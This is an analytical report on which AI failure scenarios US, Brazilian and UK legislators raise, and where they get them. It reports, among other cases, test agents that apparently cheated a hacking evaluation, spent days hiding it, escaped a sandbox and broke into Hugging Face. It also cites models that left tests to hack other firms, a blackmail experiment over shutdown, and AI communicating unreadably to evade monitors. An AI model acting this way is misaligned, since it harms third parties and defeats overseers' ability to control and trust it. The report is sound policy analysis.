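Crane asked the panel whether anyone believed the AI race might end in self-destruction, but he didn't say how that could happen. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Many members also worried about Mythos, the Anthropic model that Lord Watson later cited in the Lords, because it could apparently break into banks and government agencies.

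### Summer 2026: test models break out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an outside party had broken into its systems. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a by-product of that effort.

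This fits the researchers' idea of misalignment fairly well. It resembles the coding agent that rewrote the tests, except that hundreds of agents took part and another company suffered the damage. It was also a temporary loss of control.

Members began citing the case almost at once. At a telecommunications hearing, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, described an "unprecedented security incident" in which a model "broke out of the sandbox", the closed environment where the company was testing it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). She then turned immediately to AI that can design new pathogens, a separate danger that would normally involve a human attacker.

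The first letters came within weeks. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about its test environments and the limits of its safeguards. Their subcommittee had already held a hearing in June on what frontier models and AI agents mean for critical infrastructure. Hendrix (2026) transcribed it in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

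On 10 August, 19 Democrats wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, demanding public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In the letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) described an OpenAI model that used an unknown security flaw to escape its test environment and moved around the internet for days before anyone noticed. They cited three cases in which Anthropic's models had left a test and hacked another organisation, and said that Anthropic took months to notice. They called these incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned that hospitals and banks might be next. They also warned that AI might displace millions of workers.

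Under the coding scheme, the first part of this letter is more complete than almost anything members had previously said about loss of control. It includes a cause, a route with several steps and a status of "already happened". The letter does not explain how a hacked company could lead to "a much larger catastrophe". In a separate letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, members asked about possible negligence and complained that the company had not released the incident logs.

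Hawley opened an investigation in early September. In a letter to Altman, he cited growing warnings from experts about "the existential risks of AI", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the same letter, he called OpenAI's test "reckless", asked 16 questions and wrote of "AI models going rogue", according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). CyberScoop reported that he also accused the company of leaving important details out of its technical report. By then, senators of both parties were sending OpenAI separate questions, which ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) linked to a growing concern about AI that eludes human control.

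Another cause was an Anthropic researcher who resigned in the same weeks and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. According to LaCasse, that resignation was the main reason for talks on a safety bill between Klobuchar and two leading Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune.

### "If you break it, you pay for it"

On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Altman declined to attend. Hawley said AI agents were products and a company that made one recklessly should pay for the damage, for example if "they crash a hospital ER, they shut down a bank" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). House Democrats had also named hospitals and banks in their August letter.

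The word "rogue" suggests a machine that acts on its own, but Hawley blamed its maker. This makes political sense, because a legislator can regulate a company without settling whether an AI system has aims. But a company can be liable only after something has gone wrong, and liability would be of little use after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the company or the courts. Hawley and Blumenthal also supported a bill that would make the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and damage to civil liberties and labour markets. In 2023 Blumenthal had used a quotation about human survival to ask about jobs. Three years later, he urged support for a bill that lists the two dangers separately.

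The witnesses went further than the senators. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies that put AIs in charge of building the AIs that build other AIs. Ruben Gallego (Democrat) adopted one of the researchers' concerns when he asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicate in ways people can't read. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning it had already happened, and he said researchers had no reliable way to monitor such systems.

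Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies never report many such incidents. Ashley Moody, a Republican, spoke about fraud and harm to children. Kurt Gaudette, a witness from the security firm Dragos, gave a more reassuring example of misuse. He said an attacker had used AI to try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Such an ordinary precaution would help less against agents that find unknown flaws, as OpenAI's had done.

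### Losing to China

In May 2023 Graham told Altman that Congress would "never quite get this right" unless it did something about Chinese AI, meaning that American rules were not enough. By 2025 members more often cited China as a reason to regulate less.

Three senators made that argument at the hearing in September 2026. Rick Scott (Republican) repeatedly said that China's Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the US had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst (Republican) said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters (Democrat) said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slower development would hurt the US if China set no similar limits.

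The full argument is that rules slow American companies while China has no equivalent rules, so China takes the lead and Americans suffer. Members said the least about how Americans would suffer. Scott described a motive, and Issa said in 2025 that the US would "lose our edge on the international stage", but neither explained what China would do with better AI. Thierer had been more specific as a witness in April 2025, when he said that China wanted to export censorship and surveillance through its technology.

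Other members questioned different parts of the argument:

- **Rules make products better.** Raskin said it would be dangerous to suppose that "we need to become more like China to compete with China". He thought American laws would make American AI more durable and competitive.
- **Rules have not driven companies away.** Zoe Lofgren (Democrat) said that 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in California, the state that Issa accused of regulating too much. This is weak evidence, as most of them settled there before the state had AI laws.
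- **China has limits too.** Gallego doubted that a country which severely restricts the internet and social media would let AI agents "go crazy" in its economy.
- **The US can protect its lead in other ways.** Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) used a Banking Committee hearing in June 2026 to warn about advanced AI chips that reach China, and she and other members called for progress on a bill to stop them, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

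Mark Warner (Democrat) also argued in an interview that the US could make AI safer without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

Gallego is probably right that Beijing would not tolerate uncontrolled agents at home. But a government can restrict what its citizens use while pushing its laboratories to build stronger models, so his reply doesn't show that China would slow down. Ernst's point is strongest against a pause or a ban, under which American companies would stop while Chinese ones could continue. It applies much less to Hawley's liability bill, which would let companies keep developing AI but make them pay for reckless design.

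Some warnings about China are not arguments against regulation. In April 2026 two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating the security risks of American organisations adopting Chinese AI models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026). Their concern about Chinese models resembles Baroness Kidron's worry about US systems in British government.

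### Where the parties differ

By autumn 2026 both Republicans and Democrats feared AI agents that attack hospitals, banks or power supplies, and both had spoken about sexual deepfakes and harm to children. Warnings about discrimination and lost jobs came mostly from Democrats, although Hawley, a Republican, backed the bill that mentioned labour markets. Republicans talked more about losing to China, but Peters, a Democrat, had the same worry, and Hawley proposed new rules despite it.

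The parties differed more over whether safety rules should be compulsory. The day before Hawley's hearing, President Trump and Speaker Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Kim answered at the hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "empty declarations".

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, made the most far-reaching proposal. On 23 September he and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) reports that offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear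 weapons. Lieu called for a narrower federal law requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models.

House Democrats also planned to create a special committee on AI, with the power to compel evidence, if they won back the chamber in the November elections. Bill Foster, who led the effort with Lieu, said that AI was often the top issue when he talked to voters. On 4 December, a month after the elections, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the party was still making AI a priority.

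## What do Brazilian senators warn about?

Brazilian senators worried about the new AI regulator almost as often as about any single harm from AI. When the Senate approved its AI bill on 10 December 2024, 12 senators discussed its contents. Four warned of harm to children, and three feared censorship or the regulator. None mentioned police surveillance, the most common warning in the European Parliament, or losing control of AI, which two senators had touched on five days earlier.

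Bill 2338 of 2023 began with a committee of jurists that the Senate set up in March 2022. The jurists held 12 public hearings and wrote a draft, which Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced as a bill. A temporary committee of senators then considered it together with seven other AI bills. Carlos Viana, of the centre-right party Podemos, chaired the committee, and Eduardo Gomes, of former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, was its rapporteur. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill bans some uses of AI and places duties on "high-risk" ones. It also gives rights to people affected by AI systems. A National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, its Portuguese initials) would bring existing regulators together under one coordinating authority.

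The committee approved the ninth version of Gomes's report on Thursday 5 December. The Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024) records that Pacheco had planned to hold the plenary vote the same day, but several senators objected that they had not had time to read the text. The Senate voted the following Tuesday by the "symbolic" method, in which members who agree stay as they are and the chair notes who objects. Three senators objected, and a fourth later asked to join them.

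The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. Gomes hoped that the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025, but the Chamber's special committee on AI didn't begin its hearings until that June. If the deputies change the text, it must return to the Senate.

The table covers the 12 senators who discussed the bill on 10 December, as recorded by the Senado Federal. It leaves out the two who presided and uses the same generous standard as the counts for the other chambers.

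| What the speaker feared | Senators (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Harm to children or teenagers | 4 |
| Censorship or the new regulator | 3 |
| Rules that hold back innovation or investment | 3 |
| AI companies using creative work without paying | 3 |
| Machines taking decisions that people should take | 3 |
| Discrimination | 3 |
| False information or online crime | 2 |
| Lost jobs | 1 |
| Police surveillance | 0 |
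| Loss of control or extinction | 0 |

The numbers are so close together that reading one speech differently would change the order.

### Dismissed by a machine

Humberto Costa, of President Lula's Workers' Party, regretted that the bill did not guarantee human review of automated decisions to hire and, above all, to dismiss workers. "We cannot allow the machine to be responsible for citizens' lives," he said, adding that nobody should treat it as infallible. His concern is that workers could lose their jobs because software judged them badly. In Chueri and Törnberg's grouping of threats to work, this is closer to the control of workers than to job displacement, where software takes over the work.

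An amendment would have given Costa what he wanted by requiring human review whenever an automated system punished or dismissed a worker. Shortly before Costa spoke, Gomes had recommended rejecting it, arguing that the bill offered minimum guarantees and that the government should develop the details. After Costa spoke, Eliziane Gama, of the centrist PSD, praised the bill for requiring human review of any change to labour rights. But Gomes's account describes the bill as only guiding public policy on the subject, which supports Costa. Gama seems to have credited the bill with a protection that the Senate was about to leave out.

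Senators said little about AI replacing workers. On 5 December Zenaide Maia, also of the PSD, said that Brazilians did not want AI to replace them, and Rogerio Marinho of the Liberal Party expected it to greatly affect working relations. Neither said which jobs would be lost. Viana had been a little more specific in June, when he said that Brazil's public schools had not trained enough people for the new economy and that the country would suffer for the delay.

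### Children and the internet

Damares Alves, of the conservative party Republicanos, told the Senate on 5 December that she was in a hurry "for the children". She said a teenager had recently killed himself after an AI he talked to led him to do it. She said "we lost a boy", which leaves it unclear whether he was Brazilian. Her description resembles the case of Megan Garcia's son, which Democrats in the US House raised the following year.

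Viana described another way the same harm could happen, in which somebody else writes the harmful content and the AI system fails to remove it. He said AI could detect and remove content that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, so the law should oblige developers to make it do so. A rule on how chatbots respond to distress would help in Alves's story, where the chatbot itself does the persuading, but would do little in Viana's.

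As in the US Senate in 2023, much of the concern came from experience with the internet. Magno Malta, of the Liberal Party, recalled a parliamentary inquiry into paedophilia that had obtained data from Google in 2007. He also described watching a cartoon with his granddaughter when an advertisement interrupted it with a song promoting drugs and sex. Neither story depends on AI, although software may well have chosen the advertisement.

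Rogério Carvalho, of the Workers' Party, responded to this worry with an amendment that would have classed as high-risk the large-scale distribution or amplification of content on online services that children are likely to use. Alves, who normally opposes his party, supported the amendment. She said its supporters had come under heavy pressure that day.

Carvalho withdrew the amendment as part of an agreement in which every party dropped its requests for separate votes. Alves accepted this because another bill, 2628 of 2022, dealt with protecting children online and was already in the Chamber. The bill's author, Alessandro Vieira of the centrist MDB, asked the Chamber to stop delaying it. The AI bill kept a ban on systems that enable material depicting the sexual exploitation of minors. More speakers raised harm to children than any other fear, but senators left most of the response to Vieira's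 bill.

### Who pays for the raw material?

Costa also made the clearest argument about copyright. He said every business has to pay for its essential inputs, and an AI company's main input is human creativity, which it mines from music, literature and other works. He then reminded his colleagues that several of them had close ties to people who live on royalties, including gospel singers, performers of *sertanejo* (Brazilian country music) and authors who write for particular audiences. This was a shrewd appeal to conservatives, since it presented copyright as a concern of their own supporters as well as of left-leaning artists.

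Gomes, a conservative, agreed. He said the same right belonged to lawyers, doctors and academics whose writing AI companies use. In June he had quoted an artist who wanted AI to wash the dishes so that she could make art, rather than the reverse. Artists watched the December debate from the chamber. The Liberal Party had dropped its challenge to the copyright rules.

Three senators warned about the cost of those rules:

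- Eduardo Girão, of the free-market party Novo, said that limits on mining data would make it unworkable to train AI in Brazil. He credited research of this kind with many new medicines.
- Izalci Lucas, of the Liberal Party, feared that having to pay for past use would make it very hard to keep databases up to date.
- Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut from the same party, expected companies to train their systems on data from countries without such rules. Brazil would then lose business and end up with AI less suited to its needs.

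Pontes suggested letting each author choose whether to offer a work for training free of charge or for a fee. He thought the free works would spread much further.

His warning is the most serious of the three because it implies that Brazil could lose the industry without getting its artists paid. The warning would not hold if Brazil could charge companies that train their models abroad and sell them to Brazilians, because moving the training would then not avoid the payment. Neither Pontes nor Costa discussed whether Brazil could do this, although it matters more to the outcome than whether creativity is like any other input.

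### "Big Brother" and the regulator

Esperidião Amin, of the right-wing Progressistas, said that when he saw the regulatory system's initials, SIA, he thought George Orwell's Big Brother was being born, "naked, toothless and, as yet, an atheist". His colleagues laughed. Malta also said that he feared the SIA, but his concern was that it would be ineffective. He said that Brazil already had agencies that failed to carry out the inspections they existed for, and he doubted that a new one would do better against cybercrime. Malta added his vote against the bill at the end.

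Amin argued that under the constitution only the president can propose new government bodies, so the bill should authorise the system instead of creating it. He also proposed a list of uses that should not count as high-risk, such as narrow procedural tasks and improvements to work that people already do without AI. Most of the list closely resembles exemptions in the EU's AI Act.

Gomes accepted both ideas, but when the chair put the text to the vote he read out only the first. The new wording may have solved the constitutional problem, but it did little to address the concern about Big Brother, because a regulator with the same powers is equally intrusive whether Congress or the president creates it.

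Girão made the fullest case against the regulator. He said the definition of high risk was so vague that the government could use it to intervene in online content, which he called "disguised censorship". He also warned that the executive might be able to make rules without the approval of Congress. He cited a survey in which 61% of Brazilians were afraid to speak on social media because powerful people might retaliate.

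In a speech on 5 December, before the AI bill came up, Girão had accused the Supreme Court of censoring Brazilians since 2019 through its fake news inquiry, and had complained about the temporary ban on the social network X. He saw the AI regulator as another institution of the same kind.

Viana replied that not one line of the bill put freedom of expression at risk. People could still post whatever opinions they liked, he said, and the duties fell on those who create AI tools. He added that an earlier draft had included rules on social networks, but when opponents objected, he agreed and suspended the committee's session so that Gomes could remove them. An amendment to put online services back on the high-risk list failed on 10 December. Gomes called the provision too generic and said it could affect freedom of expression. Costa, who wanted social networks on the list, accepted the defeat.

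Viana was right about the text, but his reply does not fully answer Girão. The bill lets the authorities add high-risk uses later, so they might bring social networks back without another vote in Congress. Girão's worry is easier to understand because Viana wanted systems to automatically remove "offensive" content as well as content that encourages suicide, and people disagree about what is offensive.

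Girão also did not explain how a high-risk label would lead companies to delete posts. The label brings duties such as assessing a system's effects, but it does not by itself order a company to delete anything. Companies might delete too much to be safe, as Anders Vistisen told the European Parliament they had done under earlier rules.

Vieira gave people who distrust the Supreme Court a different reason to legislate. He argued that judges cannot refuse to decide a case because no law covers it, so if Congress does nothing, the courts will make the rules. He said senators kept criticising "the Xandão of the day", a nickname for Justice Alexandre de Moraes, while failing to act out of cowardice. Gomes had made a similar point on 5 December, saying that "the worst regulation is absent regulation". Vieira's argument is stronger than Viana's because it gives Girão a reason to legislate even if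 his fear of censorship is justified. It does not settle how much power the law should give a regulator.

### Falling behind

Girão also warned that the bill created a "bureaucratic labyrinth" for start-ups and that investors would choose countries with friendlier laws. Pontes said that if Brazil classed too many harmless uses as high-risk, large technology companies could operate elsewhere because they already work in many countries, while small Brazilian firms would have to stay and bear the cost.

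Neither senator gave a figure, but a guest had cited some at the thematic session of 11 June, a plenary sitting for debate without a vote. According to the Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), the lawyer Rony Vainzof, a consultant to São Paulo's federation of commerce, cited 2021 forecasts that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion and that the law might cut investment in AI by almost 20%. They concerned an early version of a European law, so they are weak evidence about Brazil. Estela Aranha, a lawyer on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, spoke next and said, also without giving figures, that good rules give investors and users confidence.

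Supporters of the bill also feared that Brazil would fall behind. Viana said that engineers in India improved American and European systems overnight while the systems' developers slept, and that Brazil was always late. He saw this as a reason to pass the law at once. He had also proposed an amendment to attract data centres with Brazil's clean energy, but Gomes rejected that amendment in his report.

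On 10 December Girão asked for one more thematic session and proposed 11 organisations to invite. They represented data centres, software companies, agriculture and other industries, but none represented workers, artists or consumers. Pacheco refused because the June session had already met the request. Girão objected that senators outside the committee had only five days to study the final text, which was a fair complaint whether or not one supported the bill.

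### What the June session heard about faces and loans

Many of the most detailed scenarios came from the June session, and several had disappeared by December. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a network of public-security observatories, told the Senado Federal that his project had found 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil, mostly of Black people, after facial recognition errors. In one case, the software misidentified a football supporter in the state of Sergipe as a criminal, and the governor stopped using the technology. Nunes added that robberies and thefts rose in Copacabana while police tested the technology there in 2019. That increase was in one neighbourhood over a short period, so it is weak evidence of whether the cameras work, but the wrongful detentions are direct evidence of harm.

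Pontes also took up facial recognition. He said the software makes more mistakes with Black faces, partly because of lighting in photographs, and that police databases contain more Black people because the prisons do. The two effects multiply. If the software is twice as likely to confuse two Black people as two white people, and a wanted list contains twice as many Black people as white people, an innocent Black passer-by faces roughly four times the risk of a false alert that a white passer-by does. Pontes thought that police should not rely on facial recognition alone and that it could reasonably count as high-risk for now. He expected the risk to fall as the software improved, but better software would not change who is on the list.

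Gomes told the same session that the latest draft had relaxed the limits on facial recognition for public security, in line with laws that already allowed it. Nunes objected to the number of exceptions, and Rafael Zanatta, of the research group Data Privacy Brasil, asked senators to reconsider a moratorium. In the final debates, on 5 and 10 December, no senator mentioned facial recognition, which had divided the European Parliament more than any other issue. Although nobody said so, the most likely reason is that the opposition was focusing on speech and the government's supporters wanted to protect the agreement.

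Viana opened the June session with other examples. He said an AI might refuse someone a loan after discovering that their relatives had unpaid debts, or make it harder for them to buy health insurance because their parents had certain diseases. He also warned that fake interviews with public figures would be much more dangerous than the false news Brazil had already seen.

Marcos Barbosa Pinto, of the Ministry of Finance, objected to the loan example and was glad that the draft did not class credit scoring as high-risk. He said consumers paid about 10% a year for loans in Europe and about 10% a month in Brazil, so being refused a loan did less harm in Brazil and might even protect people from debt. He added that new lenders needed algorithms to compete with the big banks, which held far more data on customers. He accepted that algorithms discriminate by sex and race and suggested changing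 the bill to deal with that. His argument is about whether Brazilians need more credit, and it does not address Viana's objection that people should not be judged by their family's debts.

### Machines that surpass people

Senators themselves briefly raised loss of control. In June Viana warned against handing certain decisions entirely to AI. He said that, in an extreme case, this could make science-fiction stories about intelligent machines destroying human lives come true. His scenario is closer to structural harm than to misalignment because it begins with people giving up decisions. It counts as a forecast because he mentioned fiction only as a comparison.

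On 5 December Dr. Hiran, also of the Progressistas, told the Senado Federal that experts were seeking a worldwide pact to slow AI down. He said that without one, people would soon lose control of systems that surpass human intelligence. This was the only direct statement of that danger in either December debate. He did not explain how control would be lost, and moved straight on to remote surgery. He said surgeons could now operate from 12,000 kilometres away, and nobody knew whether the surgeon or the hospital would be responsible if something went wrong.

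The same morning, Amin told a longer story about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 asked the company's chatbot whether it was afraid of anything. The chatbot answered that it was a person and feared being switched off, which would be its death. Google suspended Lemoine and later dismissed him. Amin concluded, "So it is not fiction."

The conversation took place, but it is not yet a failure scenario, because nothing in it goes wrong for anyone except Lemoine. A language model learns from human writing, which often expresses fear of death, so it can say it fears being switched off whether or not it would do anything to prevent it. The blackmail experiment that Lord Goldsmith described to the House of Lords in 2026 was better evidence, because the system acted in response to the threat of being switched off.

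Amin also mentioned hackers who had broken into British hospital systems, but didn't say that AI had helped them. No senator raised biological weapons in either December debate. In June, none of the first 12 guests to speak raised biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or AI escaping human control. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist, told the session that the great existential threat to humanity was climate change. She asked for the bill to include obligations and indicators to make AI systems sustainable, since they need so much computing power. Guests discussed autonomous weapons mainly to welcome the draft's ban on them.

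All three sittings took place in 2024, before the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 and the break-ins by test models in 2026, so they are best compared with the European debates of June 2023 and March 2024. Loss of control was a minor theme in those debates too.

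## Where do legislators get their scenarios?

Legislators take most of their AI failure scenarios from campaign groups that brief them, witnesses who testify to them, and published warnings by scientists, company heads and security services, which they quote. Films play a small part. Readers can identify a source from a transcript when the speaker names it or when the speaker's words match something already in print. Matching words are weaker evidence, since two speakers may share a source that neither mentions.

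### ControlAI's briefings

The best-documented source is ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. According to Hansard, on 8 January 2026 Fairfax thanked it for support "in preparing this speech", and Ritchie said she had learned from its "helpful briefings" that no technical solution was in sight. Three weeks later Hunt and Foster also thanked the group, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

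García Martínez, who leads this work, has described it in two posts. The later one, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with their staff. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, peers for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for most of the others. The group asked each legislator to support a short statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

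*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that an adviser who says AI might cause extinction has to back up the claim on the spot. García Martínez therefore began with the 2023 warning and the names of its signatories, including the heads of the largest AI companies. The rest of the pitch relied on lines that a lawmaker could remember and repeat to colleagues, such as "AI is grown, not built" and a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work.

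Peers used both lines in the Lords. Foster said on 8 January that developers grow modern AI systems instead of assembling them piece by piece, Goldsmith quoted the 3%, and Clement-Jones used both on 29 January. Fairfax attributed the 2023 warning to "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies", nearly the same words that open ControlAI's own statement. Goldsmith feared that governments would be "left scrambling for retroactive solutions", and three weeks later Foster said that the UK could not afford to be "caught scrambling with retroactive fixes". They may have read the same briefing, or Foster may have remembered Goldsmith's phrase from the first debate, where both spoke.

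The group's method probably helps explain why so many peers cited the people who build AI and so few explained how control would be lost. A three-minute speech has room for a list of famous signatories but usually not for a mechanism. García Martínez did discuss mechanisms in the meetings, explaining for example that a system needn't be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. It only has to work out that the strategy they intended is not the best one for its goals. Few speakers repeated this explanation.

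It is less clear how much credit ControlAI deserves for the January debates. Andrea (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's work "led to" both. García Martínez is more cautious and names two other causes, the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. Fairfax said he had first raised the subject in the Lords in his twenties and had spoken on it again two years earlier. ControlAI began its systematic briefings in November 2024, so it can't have prompted his concern, although it may have given him better material and more allies.

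Legislators who supported ControlAI's campaign did not always repeat its scenario. The *Campaign Statement* lists Kidron and Camrose among the supporters, but on 8 January Kidron spoke about dependence on American suppliers, and Camrose asked for an agreed definition of AGI.

### What critics say, and who else is lobbying

Criticism of the group's parliamentary work has mostly appeared on internet forums. The post *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* defends the group's approach. One reader objected that the post's only evidence of success was a list of 112 signatures, and counted just 35 MPs among them. Peers and members of devolved legislatures give up little by signing a statement, and they cannot pass a UK law without the Commons.

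*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) assesses the campaign more favourably. The post compares it with eight other UK campaigns, on subjects such as climate change and the EU referendum, and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast with about three staff. By May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses. The post comes from a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and it discloses this conflict of interest. The comparison measures how quickly members signed, which is weak evidence of how well they understood the argument.

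The signatures have since led to proposed legislation. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, a supporter, tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. His bill to ban superintelligence followed in September. ControlAI published the letter asking the prime minister to back the bill, and Stan reports that Goldsmith, Foster and 15 former ministers signed the letter. The reader's objection is now weaker, although the government still opposes the bill.

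In the US, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, names it as one of several groups behind a House bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so here too his concern came before the briefings.

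AI companies lobby on a much larger scale than ControlAI, and they concentrate on ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. This may partly explain why ministers in the Lords talked about growth while the members questioning them talked about extinction, though any government would want growth without being lobbied.

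### Witnesses at six Senate hearings

Witnesses at a hearing can influence members in public and for hours at a time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, by Rachel Leach, examined this influence in the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Three ideas kept recurring:

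- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies that build it are serving American values.

Each of these affects how members respond to failure scenarios, though none is a scenario itself. If AI is inevitable, nobody can pause it. Blumenthal said at the second hearing that he didn't think a pause was "going to happen" and compared the industry to a gold rush. If American AI carries American values, rules that slow it down seem to help China, and this became the most common warning against regulation in Congress.

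Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied the ideas and that senators repeated them with less doubt. For example, Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach also cites an earlier study by the legal scholar Ari Waldman of more than 15 Senate Commerce Committee hearings held between 2015 and 2020. At every one, industry executives described privacy as a matter of individual control.

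Other examples fit less well, because the senators spoke before the industry witnesses. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker (Democrat), who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also presents Coons's remarks about Chinese AI as an idea that senators took up from industry, but those remarks come from the first hearing and the main industry example comes from the fifth. The senators may well have heard these ideas from companies before any hearing, but the quotations don't show that.

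The witness count has a similar problem. The paper says that industry provided "ten of sixteen participants", but also that 21 people testified, and its appendix names 21. The appendix labels eight of them as simply from the technology industry and another five as having a partial or former connection to it. Those five include Marcus and Bengio, two of the industry's best-known critics. Industry was the largest group at the hearings, but it did not dominate them as heavily as the paper suggests.

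The study is one person's thematic reading and reports no second coder, so it is unclear whether another reader would have found the same three ideas. It gives examples without counts, so readers can't tell how often each idea came up. Leach was also looking for understandings that favoured industry, which made her more likely to find them. The paper concludes that the hearings left AI's present harms largely unconsidered. That is hard to reconcile with the first hearing, where senators talked at length about cloned voices, elections and jobs, or the fifth, which was entirely about election deepfakes. The study is more convincing on inevitability, an assumption that a word search would probably miss.

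### Company heads and incident reports

Members can also take scenarios from the news, even if they never meet a campaigner or chair a hearing. Hunt's speech on 29 January used a warning that Amodei had published that week and a remark that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made at Davos the week before. According to Parallel Parliament, Hunt reported that Hassabis would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, and said, "We should take him at his word." But that condition means Hassabis has committed to very little until somebody arranges a general pause. Foster used the same remark and stated the condition more clearly, as "every other country and company".

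Parliamentarians have told García Martínez that company heads exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. García Martínez replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, give the same warnings, and that some employees have risked losing millions of dollars in shares to voice their concerns. These replies address the charge of self-interest, but they don't show that the warnings are right, since sincere people can be mistaken.

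Reports of actual incidents are better evidence, but they often come from the companies involved. Anthropic itself disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign that Clement-Jones and Foster described, and peers could not check Foster's figure that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. After OpenAI's test agents carried out a break-in in summer 2026, Hawley complained of the same dependence, writing that Americans "deserve to know the details", as LaCasse reports. On 29 January Baroness Neville-Jones told the Lords that an AI program had "escaped autonomously on to the internet". She named no company, date or report, so her listeners had no way to find out what had happened.

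### Three claims from 8 January, traced

Three claims in the Lords' short debate on 8 January came from a security service, a company head and a laboratory test, but each was missing something from the original.

| Claim | At or near its origin | In the Lords on 8 January |
|---|---|---|
| The MI5 warning | "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems | Fairfax: "risks"; Harding: "very real fears" that AI could get out of control |
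| The Anthropic chief's estimate | A 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Fairfax: a 10% to 25% chance of "AI destroying humanity" |
| The blackmail test | AI models blackmail people in an invented company | Goldsmith: in an experiment, a system tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" |

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave the warning in his annual speech on 16 October 2025, and the House of Lords Library quoted the passage at length in its briefing for the debate. McCallum said he would choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering". He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never mean anyone harm. Fairfax kept the words "potential future" in his written question but left them out of his speech. The minister, Lord Leong, restored some of the caution by saying the warning was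 not about panic or science fiction.

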